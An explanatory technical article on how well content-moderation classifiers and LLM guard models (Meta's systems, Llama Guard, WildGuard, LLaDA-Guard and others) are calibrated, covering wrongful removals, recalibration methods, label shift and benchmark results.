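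The Intercept also saw that Instagram had hidden the comment quoted in its headline, which consisted only of three flag emojis. A Meta spokesperson said that the company hid the flag only in certain "offensive" contexts that broke its rules. If the comment was harmless, either a low threshold or a poorly calibrated classifier could explain why it was hidden. At a threshold of 25%, even a perfectly calibrated classifier hides many harmless comments. A score of 0.9 for three flags would be much more worrying than a score of 0.26, but the comment's score isn't public.

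Human Rights Watch reviewed 1,050 cases of suppressed content from October and November 2023 and judged that 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine. Wrongful removals were therefore common enough to find in large numbers, but the cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because Human Rights Watch had publicly asked people to send in examples of censorship and kept only those it could substantiate. It cautions that the cases do not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship.

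To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to draw a random sample of removed posts and hidden comments, have people who know the dialect label them, and compare the labels with the scores. In the invented stream above, checking the comments that score 0.9 would be enough, because 10% of them are harmless if the scores are calibrated and 50% if the scores are too high. Warren asked Meta for similar information in March 2024. She wanted every change it had made to a country's threshold in the past five years, the number of posts each change affected, and the share of Arabic posts from Palestine that it had wrongly removed and then reinstated. Meta had by then disclosed that it removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic in the nine days after the attack, but it did not separate the two languages, or removals from warnings.

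The Board has also had limited success. It asked Meta to explain publicly how it sets the thresholds for doing nothing, sending content to reviewers or removing it. In an appendix to its report on the second half of 2024, Meta declared this recommendation complete and pointed to several pages, chiefly its description of enforcement technology. On that page, Meta warns that "too aggressive" technology would remove millions of harmless posts, but it doesn't explain how it chooses a threshold. The Board had also asked for the number of automated removals under each rule and the share that human reviewers later reversed, and Meta classed that request as long-term work.

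As of 11 December 2023, Meta had not restored the thresholds for Israel and Gaza. In its progress reports on the audit's recommendations, Meta (2024, 2025) did not mention whether it had since restored them.

### Higher confidence from January 2025

In January 2025, Meta reversed direction, though for other reasons. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's filters took down too much and that Meta would require "much higher confidence" before they removed content. For less serious violations, Meta would usually wait for someone to report a post. Zuckerberg called the changes a tradeoff, because Meta would also catch "less bad stuff".

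Raising a threshold can't increase wrongful removals, whatever the scores mean, because it can only reduce the set of posts removed. It is therefore a crude remedy for scores that are too high, but it doesn't correct differences between groups of users. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability of harm in English but 50% in some dialect of Arabic, a threshold of 0.9 still treats speakers of the dialect more harshly.

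In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The estimate excludes action against large-scale spam attacks. By the second quarter of 2025, Meta had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). A company could achieve that by removing fewer posts, even if its error rate stayed the same.

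Precision is therefore more informative. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates it by having people label a sample of the content it acted on and measuring the share that truly broke the rules. Two people may review an item, and a third settles any disagreement. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* relays Meta's results for the third quarter of 2025: precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and fewer than 0.1% of all posts were removed by mistake. Users produce hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of 100 billion would be 100 million mistakes.

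These figures are hard to compare with the December 2024 figure of one or two mistakes in ten, which corresponds to a precision of 80% to 90% for both platforms together. They also can't be used to check whether the scores are calibrated, because Meta has published neither scores nor thresholds. A precision of 90% would fit well with scores that average 0.9 among the removed posts, but poorly with scores that average 0.99.

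A global average can also hide a high error rate in a language that accounts for few removals. If precision were 50% in a dialect that made up 1% of removals and 91% everywhere else, global precision would be 90.6%. The Board has asked Meta to publish error rates by country and language, which would expose such a gap.

The same concern has come up as Meta replaces human moderators with newer AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026) summarises a Guardian report from November 2026 in which unnamed employees said that the systems handle nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and often remove acceptable content. Meta replied that, in its own tests, its newer AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people. Both could be true, since the AI could make fewer mistakes on average but more in some languages.

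### A bandit that reweights risk models

Meta's researchers have described methods for dealing with two of these problems, changing trends and differences between groups. Meta has mentioned neither method in its public accounts of its wartime measures.

*Bandits for Online Calibration* (2022) addresses changing trends in the combined risk ranking that Meta uses for human review. The ranking draws on both handcrafted and learned models, and it has to account for how reliable each one is. A post scored 0.8 by a model that is usually right should rank above a post scored 0.8 by one that is usually wrong. Each model's reliability changes as people find new ways to break the rules and as Meta adds or replaces models.

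The system learns from reviewers' decisions, but only on the posts it sends them. If it wrongly rates a model as unreliable, it will stop sending that model's posts for review and never receive the decisions that would correct the rating. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying others that might be better.

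One common solution is to rank the options by an optimistic estimate instead of the average. Suppose reviewers have checked 1,000 posts flagged by an old model and found 300 violations, while a new model has had 10 posts checked and 2 violations found. The averages are 30% and 20%. Adding two standard errors gives optimistic estimates of 33% for the old model and 45% for the new one, so reviewers get more of the new model's posts. If 20 of its first 200 are violations, its optimistic estimate falls to 14% and the old model ranks first again.

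Meta uses a contextual bandit, which also uses information about each case when it chooses. The method raised the company's main measure of moderation effectiveness by 13%, which shows that the ranking improved but doesn't measure calibration. Optimism also suits human review much better than automatic removal. Checking a harmless post takes a little of a reviewer's time, whereas a system that removed posts based on optimistic estimates would take down harmless ones simply because it had little information about them.

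### Platt scaling

Wu and Resnick fitted their calibration curves with Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, the support vector machine. For a score *s*, the formula is:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·s + b)))

An algorithm picks the *a* and *b* that give the lowest log loss on a labelled sample. For a neural network, *s* is usually the logit, so *a* stretches or shrinks the logits and *b* shifts them all by the same amount. Temperature scaling is the special case in which *b* is 0, so it can correct overconfidence but can't make the shift that the label-shift formula requires when the base rate changes.

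In the calibration example, the 1,000 comments had scores of either 0.9 or 0.05, with observed frequencies of 60% and 5%. Platt scaling on the logits gives *a* = 0.65 and *b* = −1.03, which reproduces both frequencies exactly. A comment with a score of 0.8 would get a probability of 0.47. The method needs few labels because it estimates only two numbers, but it can't follow an irregular calibration curve. It leaves the ranking unchanged as long as *a* is positive.

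Platt scaling gives every item with the same score the same probability, which is a problem when items with that score break the rules at different rates in different groups. Suppose that 1,000 comments score 0.8. Of these, 800 are in a widely spoken dialect, and 720 of them (90%) break the rules. The other 200 are in a dialect that the classifier handles badly, and only 80 of them (40%) do. Overall, 800 of the 1,000 comments break the rules, so a score of 0.8 is already calibrated and Platt scaling has nothing to correct there. But anyone who reads 0.8 as a probability will expect twice as many violations in the second dialect as there are.

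### Calibration within groups with MCGrad

Multicalibration, which Linder and colleagues used to estimate base rates, rules out this kind of error. In its exact form, it requires that, for every group in a large collection and every score *p*, a fraction *p* of the group's items with that score have the label. The groups can overlap, so a comment might be in Arabic, a reply and from a new account, and the scores should be calibrated for each of those groups. Many earlier algorithms required engineers to list the groups in advance, which is difficult when nobody knows where the classifier fails.

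Tax, Perini and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, describe a method that Meta developed to find the groups itself. It relies on gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the previous trees left behind. A tree divides items by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a comment is in a certain language and whether its score is above 0.6. The method works as follows:

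1. Convert each item's existing score to a logit.
2. Build trees that predict the remaining error, which is the label (1 or 0) minus the current probability, from the item's features and its current score.
3. Add the trees' output to the logits, rescale all the logits by a single factor that lowers the log loss, and convert them back to probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities, and stop when the log loss on held-out examples no longer improves.

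In the example with two dialects, the average error is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 for the first dialect and 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 for the second. A tree that splits the comments by dialect can reduce the log loss by raising the first group's logits and lowering the second's. Over many small steps, the probabilities approach 0.9 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would no longer hide the 200 comments in the second dialect, of which 120 are harmless and 80 are violations. Unlike Platt scaling, MCGrad can therefore change the ranking of comments.

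The same logic explains when to stop adding trees. If the scores were still too high in some group that a tree could pick out, the group's average error would be negative, and another tree could lower the loss. When no tree can find such a group, the scores are close to calibrated in all the groups that trees of that size can describe. This takes repeated rounds because each round changes the scores, and items that now share a score may form a new miscalibrated group. Checking the loss on held-out examples keeps the trees from fitting chance patterns in small groups.

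MCGrad did better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 of Meta's production models. If the two methods were equally good and the models independent, the chance of MCGrad winning at least 24 times would be about 1 in 40,000. But the 27 are not identified as moderation models, so the result is only indirect evidence that MCGrad would have improved the hostile-speech or graphic-content scores. Meta's systems predict many things besides rule violations, and some of them, such as whether a user will click, have far more labels and much less disagreement about which label is right.

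MCGrad can correct the scores for a dialect only if some feature distinguishes the dialect and the labelled sample contains enough of it. It also depends on accurate labels. If reviewers who don't understand Palestinian Arabic mistake harmless comments for threats, MCGrad will calibrate the scores to those mistakes. In November 2024, Meta launched a system that detects the dialect of Arabic content and prioritizes sending it to the moderators most likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors, and labels from those moderators would also be a better basis for recalibration.

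## A 2024 calibration test of nine guard models

Outsiders can't check the calibration of the classifiers that moderate Facebook and Instagram, because Meta publishes neither their scores nor their thresholds. But Meta does release Llama Guard, a guard model that screens chatbot users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Anyone can download it, run it on labelled texts, and compare its scores with the labels. In 2024, Liu and colleagues did this for nine downloadable guard models. Developers have since released newer ones, which these results don't cover.

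### A score from two words

As mentioned earlier, a guard model's score comes from the logits (raw values, *z*) of its two label words, typically "safe" and "unsafe", rescaled so that the results add up to 1:

unsafe score = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

The rescaling leaves out all other words. If a model gives "unsafe" a 75% chance of coming next and "safe" a 25% chance, the score is 0.75. The score is also 0.75 if the chances are 6% and 2%, with the other 92% going to words that don't answer the question. Training a model to reply with one of two labels should make the second case rare, but a reader can't rule it out from the score alone.

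Scores can also depend on which symbol stands for which label. *Safety-Flag* tested general-purpose language models as moderators and swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the instructions. On one set of prompts, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the harmless items before the swap and 33% after it. On another set, the share of harmful items that OLMo-2-7B missed fell from 80% to 2%, while its false-positive rate rose from 3% to 73%. Guard models may be less sensitive to such changes because their developers train them on a fixed format.

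### Results on ordinary benchmarks

Liu and colleagues used 12 public data sets: seven of prompts, four of chatbot responses, and one of adversarial prompts with their responses. Six of the guard models classify both prompts and responses, and the other three classify only responses. The researchers compared only the models' safe/unsafe verdicts, because each model has its own list of harm categories.

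Every model had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 10%, which Liu and colleagues regard as poor. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, had the lowest average on prompts, at 14.4%. MD-Judge, from Shanghai AI Lab, had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. The highest average was about 28% on both tasks. Each model's ECE also varied a lot between data sets, with WildGuard's ranging from 4.4% to 33.8% on prompts.

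Several models were overconfident. On the prompts in WildGuardMix, a benchmark released with WildGuard, most verdicts from WildGuard, Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3 had confidence above 90%. The original Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful prompts in this set and flagged only 2.4% of the harmless ones, so nearly all its mistakes were "safe" verdicts. MD-Judge and NVIDIA's two Aegis models were not generally overconfident.

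The exact figures depend on how researchers run the test. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports lower errors for some of the same models on some of the same data sets. WildGuard's ECE was 20.6% instead of 33.8% on a data set from OpenAI, and 8.0% instead of 19.8% on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts. Llama Guard 3's ECE was about half the earlier figure on both. Differences in the models' instructions or in the binning might explain this. In both studies, WildGuard was much better calibrated on XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for excessive caution, than on the OpenAI set, so the differences between data sets are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

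### Good verdicts with bad scores

The twelfth data set contains prompts that people or programs designed to get past a chatbot's safeguards. On these, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of harmful items that a classifier catches. It depends only on the verdicts, so a harmful prompt counts as caught whether it scores 0.51 or 0.99.

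Overconfidence can't fully explain such a high ECE. Suppose all the adversarial prompts count as harmful, as they do in the plain version of this benchmark. Every flag is then correct, and an F1 score of 92.8% means WildGuard flagged about 87% of the prompts. If it had been completely confident in every verdict, its ECE would have been only 13%. For the ECE to reach 34.9%, WildGuard's confidence in its correct verdicts must have averaged 75% or less. Most of the error would therefore come from correct flags with low scores.

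For the six models that classify both prompts and responses, ECE averaged 50.8% on the adversarial prompts and 20.5% on the responses to them. Liu and colleagues suspect that the adversarial prompts differ more from the models' training data than the responses do. The mix of harmful and harmless examples may also contribute, since many of the responses are harmless even though the prompts ask for something harmful.

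The researchers also grouped the responses by the chatbot that wrote them. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% for one chatbot's responses to 37.3% for another's. The researchers interpret this as a sign that guard models handle responses from unfamiliar chatbots poorly, but each group had only 33 to 69 responses, divided among up to 15 bins to calculate ECE. Small bins produce large gaps by chance. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin of four responses, each with 75% confidence, will average 16 percentage points.

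### What may cause the errors

To look for causes, Liu and colleagues gave the six prompt classifiers an almost empty prompt, a single space, and then a prompt consisting of the word "unsafe". Neither asks for anything harmful. The table shows the "unsafe" scores:

| Guard model | Space | The word "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.245 | 0.818 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.011 | 0.165 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 0.469 |
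| Aegis Defensive | 0.706 | 0.905 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.469 | 0.835 |
| WildGuard | 0.005 | 0.080 |

The word raised every score but changed the classification from only two models, Llama Guard and Aegis Permissive. WildGuard still classified the prompt as safe, although the odds it assigned to "unsafe" rose about 17-fold.

Single-word prompts are unusual, but fragments of ordinary prompts can have a similar effect. When Lek and colleagues revealed XSTest prompts to guard models a tenth at a time, the scores often jumped from low to nearly certain at one suspicious phrase, such as "credit card details". In one version of the prompt, the rest of the text made clear that the card's owner was fictional. A score that depends on one phrase will be too high wherever that phrase is common in harmless text.

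The three Llama Guard models also partly classified the prompt when asked whether a response was safe. Liu and colleagues took 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, replaced the chatbot's response to each with a space, and asked the models to classify the response. The correct answer was always "safe" because the response was blank. The models gave "safe" an average probability of 62% to 63% after harmless prompts, but only 16% to 29% after harmful ones.

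Lek and colleagues found the same problem with real text. They paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, WildGuard's "unsafe" score rose by an average of 0.29, and the share of responses it flagged rose by 31 percentage points. Llama Guard 3's score rose by about 0.21, and the share it flagged rose by about 21 percentage points. Results barely changed for two guard models that use separate instructions for prompts and responses. A chatbot's refusal of a dangerous request could therefore get a high harm score.

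### Three ways to correct the scores

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that leave the guard model itself unchanged. Temperature scaling divides both raw values by the same number, *T*, before the rescaling:

unsafe score = e^(z_unsafe/T) / (e^(z_unsafe/T) + e^(z_safe/T))

If the raw values are 4 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the score is 0.95. With *T* = 2 it drops to 0.82, and with *T* = 5 to 0.65. A *T* above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5 but never across it, so no verdict changes at a threshold of 0.5. The method therefore can't correct a model that favours one label.

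Choosing *T* takes labelled examples. Contextual calibration needs none. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, developed it for GPT-3, whose answers depended heavily on the examples in its instructions. In one test, GPT-3 had to say whether a film review was positive or negative. When the review was just "N/A", GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that an input without content should get 50%, so they divided each label's probability by its probability for the blank input. For a guard model, after rescaling to a sum of 1, this gives:

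new odds of "unsafe" = old odds × (safe score of a blank / unsafe score of a blank)

Liu and colleagues used a space as the blank input. For Llama Guard, the odds multiplier is 0.755/0.245, or about 3. For WildGuard, it is 0.995/0.005, or 199, which turns a score of 0.01 into 0.67.

The method does not suit moderation, because a blank prompt is harmless, whereas a blank film review is neither positive nor negative. WildGuard is right to give the blank prompt a low score, so that score should not be corrected with a multiplier of 199. *LAMPO* (2024) makes the same objection for labels such as "non-hate" and "non-offensive". Zhao and colleagues never meant the method to turn scores into probabilities, and they call their goal "distinct from statistical calibration".

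Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, give another reason to distrust blanks. In a task that asks whether an answer follows from a question, a model may treat "N/A" as a good answer to "N/A". They replace the blank with a batch of real, unlabelled texts and divide each label's probability by its average over the batch:

new odds of "unsafe" = old odds × (average safe score / average unsafe score)

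The method always changes the batch's average score to 0.5. This is reasonable if about half the batch is harmful. But if 5% of the batch is harmful and the average score is a correct 0.05, the method corrects for the rarity of harmful texts as if it were model bias, multiplying the odds by 19 and raising 0.05 to 0.5.

The table shows the average ECE on the seven prompt sets, in per cent:

| Guard model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
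|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |

Temperature scaling changed little, and even its best result overstates the improvement, because Liu and colleagues chose *T* on XSTest, one of the seven sets in the average. Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but its average on the other six sets fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%.

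The method works much better when the examples used to choose *T* come from the same source as the test data. When the researchers chose *T* on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data, Llama Guard's ECE on the WildGuardMix test prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%. When they used XSTest instead, it fell to 26.0%. *Safety-Flag* fitted *T* for six general-purpose models on half of its items and tested it on the other half. ECE fell to between a sixth and about a third of its original value. For Llama-3.1-8B, the worst calibrated of the six, it fell from 36.8% to 11.8%.

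On responses, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine models but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. MD-Judge was not overconfident to begin with. Contextual calibration helped only two models and raised MD-Judge's ECE to 33.3%. Batch calibration helped five, most of them only slightly. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single method solves the problem. They recommend contextual calibration for prompts because it lowered the average ECE of every model except WildGuard, but this result depends on which prompts they tested.

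### The share of harmful prompts in each data set

An appendix to the study lists how many harmless and harmful items each data set contains. The table sets these proportions beside WildGuard's ECE on the seven prompt sets:

| Prompt set | Harmful | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13% | 19.8 | 39.0 | 23.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 33.8 | 58.7 | 33.6 |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 19.7 | 18.6 | 19.5 |
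| XSTest | 44% | 5.0 | 25.5 | 3.8 |
| Aegis | 65% | 12.0 | 26.5 | 12.7 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 4.4 | 0.2 | 25.2 |
| HarmBench | 100% | 6.3 | 0.1 | 30.6 |

Two of the sets contain only harmful prompts. Contextual calibration multiplies WildGuard's odds by 199, which pushes nearly every score towards 1. This looks like almost perfect calibration on the two harmful-only sets, but it makes calibration much worse on the two sets with the most harmless prompts. Batch calibration lowers the scores on the harmful-only sets because it treats their high average as bias, even though a high average is correct there.

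The two sets also affect the comparison between models. Without them, Aegis Permissive has the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 15.5%, and WildGuard is second at 18.1%. Contextual calibration helps five of the six models with the two sets included, but only Llama Guard and Aegis Defensive without them.

On a set where every prompt is harmful, the ideal score is always 1. ECE can still reveal harmful prompts that a model confidently calls safe, and correct flags with scores well below 1. Llama Guard missed 13 of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests but had an ECE of 32.6%, so most of its error came from correct flags. ECE on such a set can't show whether harmless prompts score too high, because a program that gave every text a score of 1, even harmless ones, would have an ECE of zero.

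A well-calibrated model would do worse than that program. Suppose that 100 prompts in a mixed stream score 0.8, and 80 of them are harmful. If a researcher builds a test set from the harmful prompts alone, those 80 still score 0.8, but 100% of them are now harmful. The test will show a 20-point gap between the scores and the actual rate of harm, even though the scores were right for the stream.

### From benchmarks to live traffic

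Adding harmless prompts to a test set isn't enough to make its ECE valid for live traffic, because ECE also depends on the proportion of prompts that are harmful. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) notes that calibration error is always defined relative to a particular data distribution. In ten of the eleven ordinary sets that Liu and colleagues used, the harmful share is above 16%, and in ToxicChat it is 13%. Real traffic tends to contain less harmful text. *TWGuard* (2026), which adapts a guard model to Taiwan, reports that 7.2% of its real-world data was unsafe, and Markov and colleagues found an undesired label on 3.4% of random texts from OpenAI's traffic.

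Llama Guard's error rates on WildGuardMix prompts show how much this matters. If it misses 60.9% of harmful prompts and flags 2.4% of harmless ones everywhere, as label shift implies, its verdicts are correct this often:

| Harmful share of prompts | "Unsafe" verdicts that are correct | "Safe" verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (WildGuardMix) | 93% | 67% |
| 7.2% (Taiwanese data) | 56% | 95% |
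| 3.4% (OpenAI's traffic) | 36% | 98% |

Suppose the model were 95% confident in every verdict. On the benchmark, 72% of its verdicts would be correct, for an ECE of 23%. If only 3.4% of prompts were harmful, 95.6% of its verdicts would be correct, and its ECE would fall to 0.6%. The model would look almost perfectly calibrated, although nearly two-thirds of the prompts it flagged would be harmless. Its many slightly underconfident "safe" verdicts would offset its few overconfident "unsafe" ones.

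Temperature scaling can't fix this, because the label-shift formula requires multiplying the odds by a constant, which temperature scaling can't do. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) also found, in medical imaging, that calibration error grew as class shares moved away from those in the development data, and that temperature scaling was not enough to correct it. A method that both scaled and shifted the scores, and accounted for the new class shares, kept the error low.

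Harmless prompts in benchmarks also differ from those in live traffic. The 250 in XSTest were deliberately worded to resemble harmful requests, unlike most prompts from ordinary users. A benchmark's labels can also differ from the policy a guard model was trained under. HarmBench counts requests that would violate copyright as harmful, so a guard model trained under a policy that ignores copyright would appear confidently wrong about them, even if it followed that policy perfectly.

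## Guard models of 2026, with saturated and with better-calibrated scores

Four guard models from 2026 come with calibration figures, and each forms its score differently. ResponseGuard, from *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), checks a chatbot's replies in one step without writing out any reasoning. LLaDA-Guard (Lek and colleagues, 2026) compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain a text. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) makes calibration part of the training. SafeLens (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) screens videos and passes the uncertain ones to a slower model.

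| Guard model | Month | Expected calibration error (ECE) | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLens, fast stage | May | 5.4% | 644 real videos |
| ResponseGuard | July | 4.3% | Public benchmarks of text and images |
| LLaDA-Guard | September | 8.8% | Seven public sets of prompts and replies |
| UniGuard | October | 5.9% to 10.0% | Three benchmarks of agent logs and custom rules |

The test data differ too much for these figures to rank the models. All the figures come from benchmarks, and none of the four papers tests calibration on live traffic.

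### A score from a single pass

ResponseGuard encodes the user's request, the reply and any image as a single vector. It compares this vector with six others learned in training, two for safe replies and four for harmful ones, on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. It then averages the similarities within each group, giving more weight to the closest matches. To get the logit, it subtracts the safe average from the harmful one and divides the result by 0.2. A sigmoid turns the logit into the score. If a reply has a similarity of 0.5 to every harmful vector and 0.2 to every safe one, the logit is 1.5 and the score is 0.82.

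Na compared ResponseGuard with GuardReasoner-VL, a larger guard model that writes about 238 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning before each verdict. On replies, ResponseGuard had an F1 score of 77.3% and GuardReasoner-VL had 76.6%. On prompts, ResponseGuard had 75.9% and GuardReasoner-VL had 78.7%. ResponseGuard took 0.07 seconds per verdict, while GuardReasoner-VL took ten seconds.

On text, ResponseGuard's average confidence was 89.5% and its accuracy was 84.7%. On images, the figures were 83.5% and 79.9%. It was therefore overconfident by a similar amount on both, and temperature scaling corrects that kind of error well. A single temperature cut its ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. Na does not identify the examples used to choose the temperature, and if they were the test examples, 1.5% understates the ECE on new data.

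Na also warns against reading the benchmark results as deployment rates. ResponseGuard can check a reply after every sentence and stop it as soon as the score reaches a threshold. In one benchmark result, with a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95% of harmful replies before they finished but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. At those rates, if 3.4% of replies were harmful, the share that Markov and colleagues found in random texts from OpenAI's traffic, about nine in ten interrupted replies would be harmless. Every sentence checked is another chance for a false alarm, so even a calibrated score for one check is not the probability that an interrupted reply is harmful.

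### Why written reasoning saturates the score

GuardReasoner-VL gave 99.8% of its verdicts a score of 0 or 1. As with other guard models, its score comes from the verdict word, but that word follows a passage of reasoning. The score therefore estimates how likely the next word is to be "harmful", given both the reply and the reasoning. If the reasoning ends with a statement that the reply contains working instructions for a weapon, "harmful" is almost certain to follow. A score of 1 may therefore be a poor guide to whether the reasoning was right, even if it predicts the next word perfectly.

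*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the same problem in language models that judge evidence. When a model writes its reasoning first, the reasoning commits it to a verdict. The verdict word then "transcribes that commitment rather than deciding it", so its probability doesn't show whether another verdict was ever a serious candidate.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, traced how the certainty builds up by cutting off a model's reasoning after each token and reading the score at that point. For one safe prompt, the "unsafe" score rose from 9% to 99%. Averaged over all the safe prompts that a model wrongly flagged, the score also rose to nearly 100%. Those averages had to end above 50% because they covered only wrongly flagged prompts, but they did not have to end near 100%.

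Other evidence suggests that the verdict forms much earlier. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found that a simple classifier could predict text-only guard models' final verdicts from their internal states near the start of the reasoning. When Na had GuardReasoner-VL redo its reasoning, pairs of runs disagreed on only 2.5% of text verdicts and 7.8% of image verdicts. The studies used different models, which may explain the conflict. Either way, the score is close to 0 or 1 by the time anyone can read it.

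Averaging the scores from many runs of the model would still mostly give values close to 0 or 1, because the runs rarely disagree. Each run gives 0 or 1, so a reply would average about 0.7 only if about 70% of its runs ended in "harmful". GuardReasoner-VL's F1 score suggests that its error rate is far above 2.5%, so it probably repeats most of its mistakes in every run.

### Distinctions that recalibration can't restore

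Suppose that a saturated guard model screens 10,000 replies, of which 1,000 are harmful:

| Score | Harmful replies | Harmless replies | Frequency of harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 0 | 200 | 8,100 | 2.4% |

Recalibration can make the scores perfectly calibrated on this stream by replacing 1 with 0.47 and 0 with 0.024. Some of the 1,700 replies that scored 1 may be obviously harmful and others borderline, but recalibration can't separate them, because any function of the score gives them all the same new value.

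An operator may be able to tolerate only a 1% false-positive rate, or 90 wrongly flagged replies. Depending on the threshold, the guard flags either 900 harmless replies or none. The operator could act on a random tenth of the 1,700 flagged replies, which would include about 90 harmless replies and 80 harmful ones. Recall, the share of harmful replies that the guard catches, would then fall from 80% to 8%. Na measured a similar loss in GuardReasoner-VL, which kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

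Sometimes the scores differ slightly, for instance 0.9999 and 0.99999. Temperature scaling can spread such scores out, but it keeps them in the same order, so the recall at a 1% false-positive rate doesn't change. Chegini and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3-8B as a guard model. At that rate, it caught 13.8% of unsafe texts when it reasoned first and 40.0% when it did not. They also found that reasoning raised accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5, by up to 11.1 percentage points. But in Na's text-only study, the same base model had an average F1 score of 81.35% when trained with reasoning and 81.42% when trained without it. It is therefore still disputed whether better verdicts require saturated scores.

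A second score that still separates the tied texts can help. Chegini and colleagues averaged a model's scores with and without reasoning. On COVID-19 questions, where the task was to spot answers that the source material didn't support, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% for the average. Reasoning helped here because the model already raised few false alarms on these questions. They did not test the average on safety.

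Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked less well than using the score from the verdict word. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, average recall on the safety tests with reasoning was 15.5% using thresholds on the stated number and 16.8% using the verdict-word score. Without reasoning, the figures were 10.0% and 30.6%. Chegini and colleagues suspect that the stated numbers take too few distinct values for an operator to set a fine threshold.

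### How likely the text is under each label

Most guard models estimate how probable each label is, given the text. LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the text is, given each label. Lek and colleagues built it from a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text by using the words on both sides. It scores a prompt as follows:

1. Place the label "unsafe" next to the prompt and hide about 15% of the prompt's tokens.
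2. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens, and scale the total up to the length of the whole prompt.
3. Repeat with two more random selections of tokens and take the average.
4. Do the same with the label "safe", and subtract the second average from the first.

The result estimates the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the text is under "unsafe" than under "safe". By Bayes' rule, multiplying this ratio by the prior odds gives the odds that the text is unsafe. If a text is nine times as probable under "unsafe", a prior of 50% gives a 90% probability that it is unsafe, and a prior of 3.4% gives 24%. To score a chatbot's reply, the model hides only tokens in the reply and leaves the user's prompt visible.

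Lek and colleagues use a prior of 50%, so the prior odds are 1 and the score is the sigmoid of the log-likelihood ratio. An operator who knows the true share of unsafe texts can add the logarithm of the prior odds to the log-likelihood ratio before applying the sigmoid. If 3.4% of texts are unsafe, that means subtracting 3.35.

Bayes' rule gives the right probability only if the likelihoods are right, and LLaDA-Guard approximates them from a few samples of hidden tokens. Its training loss includes both a term for predicting the hidden tokens under the correct label and the ordinary log loss on the final score. The 40,000 training examples were half safe and half unsafe, matching the 50% prior. Some of the score's calibration could therefore come from conventional training on balanced labels.

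### LLaDA-Guard and Qwen3Guard on benchmarks

Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with 12 other guard models on seven data sets that it had not seen in training. Its average ECE of 0.0875, or 8.75%, was the lowest. The table gives the ECE of four of the models, in per cent:

| Data set | LLaDA-Guard | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 4.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
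| OpenAI Moderation | 16.0 | 7.1 | 20.6 | 26.9 |
| XSTest | 5.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| SafeRLHF | 4.8 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 11.4 |
| BeaverTails | 14.2 | 26.6 | 12.7 | 12.0 |
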